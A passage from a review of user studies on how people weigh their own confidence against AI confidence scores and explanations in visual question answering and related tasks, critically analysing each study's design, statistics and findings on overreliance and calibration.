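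Multicalibration also needs a lot of data. In the card game, the researchers used 6,240 rounds to estimate just 20 values (five for each of four levels of human confidence). The rounds came from the 260 people who remained in the calibration group after exclusions, each of whom played 24. A VQA developer would need questions with known answers, along with confidence ratings from people like the intended users. The developer would also have to collect new ratings whenever a new model made different mistakes.

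## How people combine the two in practice

*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) tested all four combinations of high or low self-confidence with high or low model confidence in one experiment. Its 112 participants worked with tables, not images. They read eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. After rating their confidence from 1 to 7, they saw the model's prediction and could change their own.

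The researchers chose 56 questions, 14 for each combination of human and model confidence. The model counted as sure if its confidence was at least 80% and as unsure if it was 65% or less. The researchers also picked questions that looked easy or hard for people and checked their choices with 15 other people. For humans, "sure" and "unsure" therefore describe the question, not how confident a particular participant was. Each participant answered four questions from each combination.

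The participants were in four groups of 28. The first group saw only the model's prediction. The second also saw the model's confidence, the third saw both of these and how often predictions of that kind were right, and the fourth saw all of this and explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first answer to the final one. Each figure is based on 112 decisions, so one additional right answer raises it by 0.9 points.

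| Person | Model | Prediction only | With confidence | With confidence and record | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Sure | +22.3 | +10.7 | +7.1 | +8.0 |
| Sure | Unsure | –2.7 | +0.9 | –1.8 | –2.7 |
| Sure | Sure | +4.5 | –2.7 | –5.4 | –5.4 |
| Unsure | Unsure | +5.4 | +8.9 | +8.9 | +6.3 |

### The person is unsure and the model is sure

People gained most from the model in this case. In the group that saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose by 10.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 17.9). The gain was significant in every group except the third.

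The largest gain, 22.3 points, was in the group that never saw a confidence score, so the displayed score can't have caused it. People were probably often wrong on these questions and the model often right, so following its answer helped whether or not they knew how confident it was. That group also had more room to improve, because its initial answers were right 70.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% in the other group.

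After receiving the advice, all four groups scored between 77.9% and 79.9%. Papantonis and Belle emphasise that only the groups that saw a confidence score did significantly better than the model, which was right 75% of the time. But the first group, which didn't see the score, reached 77.9%, and the second, which did, reached 78.5%, so the score itself added very little.

Knowing the model's record visibly affected what people did. The third group knew that the model was right 91% of the time when it predicted a lower salary and 59% when it predicted a higher one. When they were unsure and disagreed with a confident model, they switched to its prediction 89% of the time if it predicted a lower salary and 41% if it predicted a higher one. The second group, which saw only the confidence score, switched 60% of the time for lower predictions and 57% for higher ones. There were too few disagreements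 for a reliable statistical test, and the extra information did not measurably improve the third group's final answers.

A high confidence score can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answer. The researchers had written the advice in advance, and it was right on ten of the puzzles. A pilot suggested that people working alone would be right about 26% of the time.

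The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. It was misleading on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers on puzzles with helpful labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels.

Fregosi and colleagues also calculated an index of how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice, where 1 means they gave it up as often as they kept it. People usually kept their right answers, but they gave them up more often when the wrong advice came with high confidence (0.46) than with low confidence (0.14).

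In the paper, "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" describe the label on each individual puzzle. Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors, and each of these would count as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore compares helpful scores with misleading ones, not a calibrated model with an uncalibrated one.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the puzzles with misleading labels may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty. No group saw the advice without a label. But the direction of the effect is a concern for VQA, because a model with saturated scores gives high confidence to all its errors.

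### The person is sure and the model is unsure

Here the model made almost no difference to accuracy. The group that saw the model's confidence had a net gain of 0.9 points, or one more right answer in 112 decisions, and the other groups lost between two and three points. None of these changes was significant. The interval for the group that gained runs from –5.4 to 6.3 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

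Papantonis and Belle conclude that people relied on their own knowledge, and participants' ratings support this. After each decision, people rated how much they had relied on the model and how much they trusted its prediction. Across all the groups, when people were sure, they reported relying on the model 7.8% less but trusting its prediction 5% more, probably because they trusted a model that agreed with them without feeling that they had used it. When the person and the model agreed, the person rated their reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of cases.

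Self-confidence seems to matter more than model confidence in these ratings, because the model's confidence changed reported reliance by only 2.4% on average. But that average includes the first group, who did not see the model's confidence score. In the second group, reported reliance was 9.8% higher when the model's confidence was high. It hardly changed in the third and fourth groups, perhaps because they had other information to use.

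Keeping one's own answer is sensible if one's confidence is justified, but someone who is confidently wrong gets little help from a model that is right but unsure. In the puzzle experiment, Fregosi and colleagues calculated a second index for people who first answered wrongly and then received right advice. The index is above 1 if they kept the wrong answer more often than they corrected it. It was about 6 when the advice came with low confidence and about 0.5 when it came with high confidence. These figures cover both sure and unsure participants, because the paper doesn't separate them.

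### Both are sure

If people and the model are both usually right when they are sure, they will mostly agree, and combining their answers will gain little. But accuracy fell by 2.7 to 5.4 points in the three groups that saw the model's confidence, while it rose by 4.5 points in the group that saw only its prediction. Only the fall in the group that also saw explanations was statistically significant, and its confidence interval nearly includes zero.

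Papantonis and Belle suggest that high scores and explanations led some people to give up right answers. This fits the puzzle experiment, in which confident wrong advice did the most damage, but the evidence is weak. A fall of 5.4 points is six decisions out of 112, and Papantonis and Belle don't test whether the groups differed in this case.

### Both are unsure

When both the person and the model were unsure, accuracy rose in all four groups, by 5.4 to 8.9 points, though the increase was significant only in the third group. An unsure model can still help if it is right more often than the person would be alone, for example 60% of the time rather than 50%.

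This also helps to explain an earlier result from *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). Its 72 participants used a similar table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice questions, they made 40 predictions, each time choosing between their own answer and the model's. The 40 questions included eight from each ten-point band of model confidence between 50% and 100%.

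Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. They chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. Those who weren't shown the confidence chose the model's answer about equally often at every level. The pattern was the same when people had to decide whether to use the model's answer without seeing it.

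People followed the model more often when its confidence score was high, as intended, but their decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues propose that the same cases were hard for both the model and the participants. People usually agreed with the model already when its confidence was high, so following it more often changed few answers. When its confidence was low, people also found the question hard, and their own answers were no better than the model's.

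In a made-up example with 100 questions, the model's confidence is high on half of them. The model gets 45 of those 50 right and 30 of the other 50, while the person gets 38 and 27 right. The totals, 75 for the model and 65 for the person, match the overall percentages in the experiment. If the person follows the model when its confidence is high and their own judgement when it is not, they get 45 + 27 = 72 right, fewer than the 75 they would get by accepting every answer from the model. A low confidence score is a good reason to reject an answer only if the person is likely to do better.

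Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that people were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, and that the gap was smaller where the model was unsure. They also tried to give people an advantage by training a second model that ignored marital status and telling participants that they had this extra fact. That made no difference to the results, but the second model was almost as accurate as the first (83% compared with 84% on other data), so the extra fact gave people little to add. Each of the eight versions of the experiment also had only nine people, so the study could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

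In both experiments with salary data, a model's answers could help people, but adding a confidence score did not measurably increase the benefit, even though people paid attention to the score.

### When people have no evidence of their own

A person can also answer without having looked at the image or video. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people each answered nine open questions about news and history clips lasting up to about four minutes. They could watch as much or as little of the clips as they liked. Some had only the clips, and others also had a chat assistant that could process them. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third.

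The researchers counted a person as having watched the passage containing the answer if they had played more than half of it. People who had not watched the passage and had the deceptive assistant got about 20% of answers right. People who skipped the passage in the longer videos and had no assistant were right about half the time, so people did much worse with the deceptive assistant than with none.

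The deceptive assistant did much less harm to people who had watched the relevant passage. Their accuracy was 9.4 points lower for short videos and 5.1 points lower for longer ones than without an assistant. But in the deceptive round, people who had skipped the passage gave 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones.

People rated their confidence in each final answer from 1 to 5. The average was around 4.5 in all conditions. It was only modestly lower when people had skipped the passage, and having an assistant hardly affected it. People who had watched the passage therefore gave almost the same rating as people who had accepted a false answer. The assistant displayed no confidence score, so people's high confidence did not come from seeing one.

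People chose whether to watch, and those who watched may have been more careful or more suspicious, so the difference between the two groups isn't entirely due to watching. People asked the assistant and then watched the passage more often when it was deceptive. They did so for 15.7% of answers on short videos, compared with 7.9% with the helpful assistant, and for 13.8% compared with 9.9% on longer videos. The deception was also extreme, because more than 90% of the assistant's answers in that round were wrong, right after two rounds in which it had been reliable.

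Following an assistant with a good record is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the answer. If there are only two options, equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian rule would also choose the model's answer. These participants could have looked, but their high confidence gave them no reason to. A blind person who asks what is in a bottle also lacks evidence but can't look at the photograph.

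### Deciding whether a model should answer a visual question

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) included VQA as one of three tasks in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants used the same simulated assistant for ten visual questions, ten grammar checks and ten travel plans, in varying order. The visual questions required everyday knowledge as well as the image. The assistant was scripted to be right 90% of the time on the visual questions, 60% on the travel plans and 30% on the grammar checks.

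For each question, people chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw both the assistant's answer and the correct one. The assistant did not display its confidence. People rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next question right and how confident they were in their own ability to do the task. They gave these ratings before seeing the next question, so they were stating general expectations rather than judging a particular answer.

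People handed visual questions over to the assistant more often than grammar checks. Those who expected the assistant to be right were more likely to let it answer, but their expectations made significantly less difference than they did for grammar. Biswas and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to people already handing over most often where the assistant seemed good. Something about visual questions themselves could also explain it. The experiment can't be used to separate these explanations, because the assistant's accuracy was always 90% on VQA and never 90% on the other tasks.

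The most precise estimates combine all three tasks. The odds that a person let the assistant answer were about 21% higher when their expectation of it was ten points higher, and about 14% lower when their self-confidence was ten points higher. The paper's coefficients contradict its introduction, which says that self-confidence had no effect once expectations were taken into account. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment on abstract visual puzzles, more confident people also adopted the model's answer less often.

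People also carried their expectations from one task to the next. If their rating of the assistant was ten points higher at the end of one task, it was about three points higher at the start of the next. Someone who had just watched the assistant fail at grammar would start the visual questions expecting too little of it. People could easily make the same mistake with VLMs that handle many kinds of task through one interface.

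Feedback corrected these expectations slowly. The researchers had asked people in advance how a right or wrong answer would change their rating, and used the replies to calculate how far a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would move. For example, if someone starts at 60% and treats this belief as if it rested on four earlier answers, one right answer should raise it to (0.6 × 4 + 1)/5 = 68%. Participants moved about half as far as calculated, which would take this person to 64%. The true shortfall may be smaller, because careless replies to the advance questions would make the calculation less accurate and the estimate of one half too low.

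### When people ignore the scores

In a quiz tournament with text questions, displayed confidence had much less influence than it did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. Each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16 for each game. On questions the team discussed, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw both AI answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before deciding on a final answer.

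The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4%, and the final answers were right 81.7%. Someone who always picked the right AI answer when there was one would have scored only 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementarity.

Teams mostly revised their answers without relying on the confidence scores, which did not strongly predict these changes. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons players gave for revising an answer. Agreement with an AI's answer or between the two AIs accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, and the confidence scores for only 2.2%. The last figure could be too low because players may have been influenced by scores they did not mention.

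Ignoring the scores was sensible in this setting. The 16 AI teammates calculated their confidence in different ways, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When the players and the AI teammates disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher model confidence was hardly better than guessing. By contrast, participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment saw well-calibrated scores from a single model and had 20 practice questions to get used to them.

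The players' own knowledge mattered a great deal. In about half of the decisions, they had no first answer or weren't confident in it. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. This resembles the large gains among unsure people in the salary experiment, but the comparison is loose because the tournament did not assign confidence scores at random. High confidence may have coincided with better explanations or easier questions, and the players could also rely on each other and on what they had learned about each AI teammate.

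### Too much weight on oneself or on the model

A simple formula describes how much weight someone gives to each side on a yes-or-no question. As before, h is the person's confidence in "yes" and b is the model's. Their final confidence p is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_h \log\frac{h}{1-h} + w_b \log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

With even prior odds, the Bayesian rule sets both weights to 1. In the earlier example, where a person is 70% sure of "yes" and a model is 80% sure of "no", the rule gives "no" a probability of 63%. Someone who gives the model only half its proper weight ends up 54% sure of "yes" and keeps their answer. Someone who gives it double weight picks the more likely answer, "no", but is far too confident in it at 87%.

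None of these experiments estimated the weights, but the results suggest that they vary with the situation. The viewers who skipped the video put almost all their weight on the assistant. The quiz players leaned slightly too far toward their own answers. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and when their own answer was correct, they gave it up for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. Both percentages are small, and they have different bases.

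In the puzzle experiment, the same group of people made both errors. They tended to reject correct advice labelled as low confidence, and were more easily misled by wrong advice labelled as high confidence. The label was helpful on eight of the 15 puzzles that had a high or low label, hardly better than chance, yet people's decisions depended heavily on it. In terms of the formula, they gave substantial weight to a score that deserved almost none. But they could not have known this at the start, and people who have had no chance to check a model's scores have little choice but to trust them.

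### Too much weight on agreement

When the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the two weights should add up to less than 2. For the imaginary pair who are always 80% sure and always wrong on the same images, weights of one half each keep the combined confidence at the correct 80%, but weights of 1 raise it to 94%.

The quiz tournament offers some indirect evidence of how much weight people give to agreement. When one AI teammate repeated the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, the players failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it is often reasonable to keep an answer that two of three sources support. The 64.5% counts only cases in which the players were wrong, so to show that they trusted agreement too much, one would also need to know how often they were right when one AI agreed with them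 and the other did not.

Teams were also swayed when their two AI teammates agreed. When both gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 45% when they disagreed. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one gave it up more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Several of the AI teammates were built on the same commercial language models, so agreement between two of them may have been weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

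In the salary experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people's errors probably overlapped with the model's, since both struggled with the same cases. But the experiment recorded only which answer people chose, not how sure they were afterwards. When a person and a model agree on a yes-or-no question, the person's answer stays the same, so giving the agreement too much weight affects only their final confidence. To detect this error, an experiment has to record final confidence as a percentage and compare it with how often the person and the model are right when they agree.

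## Explanations and judging whether the model is right

A person's final answer depends on both their self-confidence and their confidence in the model's answer, so researchers can't work out either one from it. For example, someone who keeps "afternoon" after the model has answered "noon" may distrust the model, or may be confident in their own answer because they saw the hands of the clock. Some experiments avoid this problem by asking people only whether the model is right. Since people don't give their own answer, an explanation that changes their judgement has changed their confidence in the model's answer.

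The separation is incomplete when people see both the image and the model's answer, because they can answer the question themselves and compare. Some experimenters therefore hide the model's answer and ask people to judge how well the system is likely to do on the question. Others hide the image, so people see only the model's text.

### Six groups predicting a system's failures

Alipour and colleagues hid the system's answer until their 90 participants had predicted whether it would be right and rated their confidence. Each trial ended with feedback, including the correct answer. The trials drew on a pool of 3,969 image-question pairs, which excluded yes-or-no and counting questions. There were six groups of 15 people, and each person did as many trials as they could in an hour.

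| Group | What people saw before predicting | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Image and question only | 4,124 |
| Spatial attention | A heatmap of the regions with the most weight | 1,826 |
| Active attention | The same kind of heatmap, which people then redrew to get a second answer | 1,021 |
| Semantic | Boxes around relevant objects, a diagram of how the objects relate, and a text | 1,261 |
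| Object attention | Highlighted objects instead of regions | 1,435 |
| All | All the explanations together | 846 |

The total was 10,513 trials. In the five groups with explanations, blocks of five trials with explanations alternated with blocks of five without.

Alipour and colleagues report that predictions were more accurate overall in every explanation group than in the control group. The explanations mainly helped people predict when the system would be wrong, as the difference in accuracy was significant only for its wrong answers (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 for its right ones).

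People who merely become more suspicious of a system also predict more of its failures, but they more often expect failure when it is right. The improvement in overall accuracy (p = 0.0001) is some evidence that more than suspicion was involved. It isn't conclusive, because suspicion alone can also raise overall accuracy if people start out expecting too much of the system. The p-values also overstate the evidence, because the chi-squared test behind them assumes independent trials, but people in the control group averaged 275 trials each.

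The group that saw all the explanations did no better than the others, and in interviews some participants said that there was too much information or that the explanations contradicted each other. People in the active attention group were more confident in their first predictions than people in the other explanation groups. Alipour and colleagues interpret this higher confidence as trust, but the group was also less accurate on average.

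Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before making their prediction. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the system was right and less accurate predictions when it was wrong. People may have found an explanation helpful when it made the system look competent. That would also fit the main result, because a heatmap that highlights the wrong object looks unhelpful but is a sign that the system is likely to fail.

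Human annotators wrote the object names and descriptions in the semantic explanations, so these were generally true of the image, and the system's weights determined only which ones appeared. If an explanation for the clock photograph described a tree instead of the clock, the user would expect a wrong answer. A VLM's own text lacks this advantage because the model can write about the clock whether or not it used the clock to answer.

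### A correlation between people's confidence and the system's

In their introduction, Alipour and colleagues report a "substantial correlation" between people's confidence in their predictions and the system's confidence (the probability of its top answer). They take this as evidence that people had formed a picture of the system that let them judge when to trust it. The results section offers weaker support. It compares the two kinds of confidence only on trials where the person's prediction was correct, and its text gives no correlation coefficient. It reports instead that people who saw explanations were consistently more confident than the control group.

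Leaving out the incorrect predictions can create a correlation between a person's confidence and the system's, even if the person knows nothing about the system. Suppose someone predicts success or failure by tossing a coin, and rates their confidence at 4 out of 5 for every predicted success and 3 for every predicted failure. Suppose also that the system is right 90% of the time when its confidence is high and 30% of the time when it is low. When the system's confidence is high, 90% of the person's correct predictions are predictions of success, so their average confidence on correct predictions is 3.9. When the system's confidence is low, only 30% are, and the average is 3.3. If the incorrect predictions are included, the average is 3.5 at both levels and the correlation disappears.

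If there is a real correlation, it can't be because people saw the system's score on the same trial, since they saw that score only after giving their rating. They may have learned from earlier trials what the system was good at, or noticed difficulties that also affected the system. A dark, cluttered photograph can lower both a person's confidence and the system's, even if the person has never seen the system answer anything. In trials with explanations, the heatmap may also have revealed some of the system's uncertainty, since it came from the same network as the probabilities.

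An experiment with two systems could separate learning about a system from responding to visible difficulty. One system might be good at colours and bad at reading text, and the other the reverse. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one system and give them feedback on its answers. Everyone would then see the same new images, without explanations or further feedback, and estimate how likely their system was to be right. If people had learned about their own system, their estimates would follow its confidence more closely than the other system's. If they were only responding to visible difficulty, the two groups would give the same estimates. The analysis would have to include every trial, not just those with correct predictions.

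### Feedback helped, but heatmaps did not

An earlier experiment included a group without feedback, which gives some idea of how much people can tell from visible difficulty alone. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), 280 online workers predicted the behaviour of a VQA system that picked from 1,000 possible answers. Each worker saw a single question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the system would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 images were for training and the last 50 for testing.

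Workers who received no feedback predicted success or failure correctly 62.7% of the time, hardly better than the 58.3% they would have reached by always predicting success. Feedback during training raised accuracy by 13.1 percentage points, to about 76%. It helped even more with predicting the exact answer, raising accuracy from 21.3% to 51.1%. For example, workers learned that the system usually answered "What time is it?" with something like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

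These results suggest that learning about a system matters more than visible difficulty, at least when the same question is repeated. They don't show what caused the correlation reported by Alipour and colleagues, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's predictions, not their confidence.

The explanations made no significant difference, whether or not workers also received feedback. Workers saw heatmaps of the image and the question's words, heatmaps from another method called Grad-CAM, or a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers.

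The bar chart contained little useful information. A simple program that predicted success whenever the system's top confidence exceeded a threshold was right only 60% of the time, so even someone who used that score well could have gained almost nothing from it. The Grad-CAM heatmaps contained more information. A program that used the question and the heatmap was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 65% for one that used the question and general features of the image. But these programs had learned from a large part of the dataset, while people had at most 50 examples with feedback. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

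### Explanations in an image-guessing game

In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) tested explanations in a game. The system secretly picked one of several similar images, and the player had to identify it by asking the system questions. To win, players had to decide which of the system's answers to believe, though they did not rate the answers.

In one version, about 60 people in six teams played 206 games of 20 images each, and could give up two extra points to see an explanation. They won 47% of the games in which they used explanations at least once and 28% of the others. But the players chose when to use explanations, and used them in 61% of the games in the first half and 91% in the second. Games with explanations were therefore more often played by people who already had some practice.

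In the other, better-controlled version, 69 online workers played 1,469 games with five images each. Most alternated between five games without explanations and five with one type of explanation, and some never saw any. One type was heatmaps. Another showed the system's answers, for each image, to five questions related to the one the player had asked.

| Explanation | Games won with explanations | Games won by the same group without |
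|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Related questions and answers | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| All three groups | 69.3% | 64.3% |

Ray and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.1 points, but the table shows 5.0. The 8.1 points come from comparing games with explanations to everyone's first five games, before anyone had practised. They found no solid evidence that players who never saw explanations improved with practice, but comparing within the same groups is still safer. The related questions helped significantly (p = 0.0019), but heatmaps alone did not (p = 0.1).

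Other workers rated how correct the explanations were. Incorrect explanations lowered the share of games won, apparently because they made players doubt correct answers. Correct explanations were generally not enough to raise it. But when most of the system's answers in a game were wrong, players did better if at least one explanation was good.

### Why the early results differ

One difference between the explanations is whether people could check them. In the game, players could compare the system's related answers with the images in front of them. If the system also reported a toilet in a picture of a bathtub, the player learned something about how it made mistakes. A heatmap shows which parts of the image the system weighted most, but not how it identified the object there. The region around a clock can light up even if the system gets the time wrong.

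This can't be the whole explanation, because Alipour and colleagues report improvements in their heatmap groups too. Their participants saw a different question on almost every trial, so feedback on one trial did little to help them judge the next, and the explanations could help more. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers saw the same question 50 times with feedback, which may have taught them most of what they could learn. Players in the game could also act on a doubt by asking another question, while people predicting failures had only one chance.

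Sample size and statistics may also matter. Chandrasekaran and colleagues spread 280 workers over two tasks, seven questions and several combinations of feedback and explanation, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Alipour and colleagues used a statistical test that made small differences look more certain than they were. Because the studies differ in all these respects, comparing them can't show which difference was decisive.

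### Explanations and beliefs about what a system can do

A user who knows that a system can't see colours can ignore its answers about colours and still trust its answers about shapes. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether written explanations help people notice such a limitation. They gave VQA systems either a colour image or a greyscale version of it. The 160 participants always saw the colour image and did not know that the systems were sometimes given greyscale. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations.

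The images were photographs and computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers chose questions that a system answered correctly from the colour image but incorrectly from the greyscale one, so the missing colour was the likely cause of each error. For every answer, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, that it understood the scene, and that it was competent overall.

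The table shows the ratings for the greyscale images, averaged over the four combinations of system and image type.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognising materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understanding the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colours, although every answer was wrong. Higher ratings for shapes may have been justified, because a greyscale image still shows shapes and an explanation can mention them correctly. The higher rating for colours was a mistake, because the systems had no colour information.

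The explanations encouraged this mistake by naming colours. One system was given a greyscale photograph, answered that the season was fall and explained that "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had presumably guessed that the trees were green because it recognised them as trees. Since trees usually are green, a person looking at the colour photograph would find the explanation accurate and conclude that the system could see colour.

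All the ratings stayed below the midpoint of 3. People knew that the answers were bad, and the explanations made them judge the systems less harshly. This is a weaker effect than the illusion of competence that Sieker and colleagues describe. When people saw explanations, the rating for colours was also slightly lower relative to those for shapes, materials and scenes, which is a small sign of the diagnosis the researchers had hoped for.

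The design made that diagnosis difficult. Each participant judged 32 answers from a mixture of systems, with colour and greyscale inputs in the same session, so nobody could become familiar with one faulty system over many trials. The experiment shows how an explanation affects the impression people form of a system from a single answer. Someone who uses the same system every day might eventually notice that it gets colours wrong.

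### Judging an answer without seeing the image

He and colleagues tested people who had to rely on the model's text without seeing the image, as blind users do and as the viewers who skipped the video did. Participants saw a question, an answer from the small VLM LLaVA-v1.5-7B and an explanation the model wrote after answering. They said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. The researchers chose 100 questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice set that requires everyday knowledge, and 100 from VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people. The model answered exactly half of each set correctly.

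A supplementary experiment revealed the answer and the explanation in stages. In seven groups that judged A-OKVQA answers, 63 to 86% of the responses were "unsure" when people had seen only the answer. After they read the explanation, this fell to 17 to 38%. Among the responses that weren't "unsure", average accuracy was about 59% before the explanation and 60% after it. The explanations made many more people willing to judge but hardly improved their judgements. (People earned a bonus only for judgements at a later stage, so they had little reason to be careful at these two.)

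In the main experiment, people who saw explanations without any score believed 60.7% of the wrong answers on A-OKVQA. Without seeing the photograph of the clock, a reader can't tell whether the shadows suggest that the sun is at its peak.

### Scoring the explanation

He and colleagues therefore calculated two scores for each explanation. Visual fidelity measures whether what it says about the image is true. A language model turns the explanation's claims into yes-or-no questions, and a VLM (GPT-4o in the main experiments) answers them by looking at the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers:

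$$S_{\text{fidelity}} = \frac{\text{number of claims confirmed}}{\text{number of claims checked}}$$

The explanation in the clock example scored 0.50. An explanation with two claims would get this score if, say, the checker confirmed that there was a clock on the building but not that the sun was at its peak.

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. The method removes the answer options from the explanation's text and turns each option into a statement, such as "The photo reflects noon". Another model then estimates the probability that the explanation implies each statement. The score is the chosen answer's share of the total:

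$$S_{\text{contrast}} = \frac{P(\text{explanation implies chosen answer})}{\sum_{a} P(\text{explanation implies answer } a)}$$

In the clock example, the probability was 0.98 for "noon", 0.72 for "afternoon" and close to zero for the other two options, which gives a score of 0.57. The explanation mentioned a clock without giving the time, so it fitted "afternoon" almost as well as "noon".

An explanation can have one high score and one low one. "There is a clock on the building" is true but doesn't favour any option, while "The clock shows twelve" strongly favours noon even if the clock actually shows three. Multiplying the scores gives a low number if either is low. For the clock explanation, the product is 0.50 × 0.57, or 0.29.

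### What the scores changed

Showing people the product raised their accuracy on A-OKVQA by 11.1 percentage points and cut the share of wrong answers they believed by 15.4 points. Both figures are in the abstract of the July 2026 version of the paper by He and colleagues. Another group saw a random number with the same label as the product, and the comparison with this group changes how the second figure should be interpreted. Each group judged 150 correct answers and 150 wrong ones. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages, and accuracy excludes "unsure" responses.

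| Shown with the explanation | Correct answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 118 of 150 | 91 of 150 | 59.1% |
| Random score | 104 of 150 | 76 of 150 | 59.9% |
| Product of the two scores | 122 of 150 | 68 of 150 | 70.2% |

People who saw the product believed 23 fewer wrong answers than people who saw no score. But people who saw random numbers believed 15 fewer, so about two-thirds of the reduction could come from any number that makes people more cautious. People who saw random numbers also believed fewer correct answers, and their accuracy hardly changed. The real scores reduced belief in wrong answers without reducing belief in correct ones. The gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the scores help than the fall in over-reliance is.

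Each score was less effective alone, with an accuracy of 62.9% for visual fidelity and 64.1% for contrastiveness. For visual fidelity, a short text worked better than a number. Accuracy was 68.6% when people read which details the checker had and had not confirmed. A list of the other answers that the explanation supported did not help in the same way, and accuracy was 61.3%.

On the questions from blind people, the fidelity score raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.7%, and the text version raised it to 69.1%. People were also less likely to believe wrong answers, but some of this may again be general caution, because no group saw random scores for these questions. He and colleagues did not test the scores with blind users.

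Participants seemed to treat the number as an ordinary confidence score, without caring much what it meant. When the researchers showed the product of the two scores under the name of just one of them, accuracy was 67.5% or 68.5%, close to the 70.2% with the general label "AI Confidence that the explanation is correct". No group saw the model's own confidence, so we don't know whether it would have worked as well.

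The probability of the answer's first token might have been a strong alternative to the product on A-OKVQA. For LLaVA's answers to 500 of these questions, the token probability had a calibration error of only 0.046, compared with 0.164 for the product. The product separated right from wrong answers somewhat better, with a difference in average score of 0.320 compared with 0.252. On the much harder questions of MMMU-Pro, the token probability barely separated right from wrong answers, with a difference of 0.055, but the product reached only 0.090.

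Participants were also indirectly getting a second opinion from a better model, because the checking model, GPT-4o, answered 91% of the 500 A-OKVQA questions correctly and LLaVA answered 70%. A developer with access to GPT-4o could have it answer the question instead. He and colleagues found that two smaller open models could replace GPT-4o as the checker and still separate right from wrong answers on average, but they did not show the smaller models' scores to people.

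### Explanations that people can check against a document

Answers about documents are easier to check because a person can read the relevant line. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about scanned pages in three steps. It highlights the regions relevant to the question, draws a box around where it expects the answer, and then reads the answer only from inside the box. The box therefore shows what the system could use to produce its answer, unlike a text explanation written afterwards.

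In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the publication expenses for 1987. The system draws the box in the right place but reads "10,646" instead of "10,596". A user who looks inside the box can correct the mistake without searching the page.

Seventeen unpaid volunteers evaluated 204 examples. They correctly identified 88% of the system's right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. When they saw only the visual explanation and had to answer the question themselves, they found the correct answer in 88% of the cases where the system had been right and 15% of those where it had been wrong. This difference is largely due to the design, because the box usually contained the answer when the system was right but not when it was wrong.

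Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people verify answers without causing blind trust. But participants in the evaluation never judged answers without explanations, and they might have caught just as many errors by reading the page. The claim about trust rests partly on a questionnaire in which participants said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong (5.76 out of 7), but the experiment didn't test whether they would.

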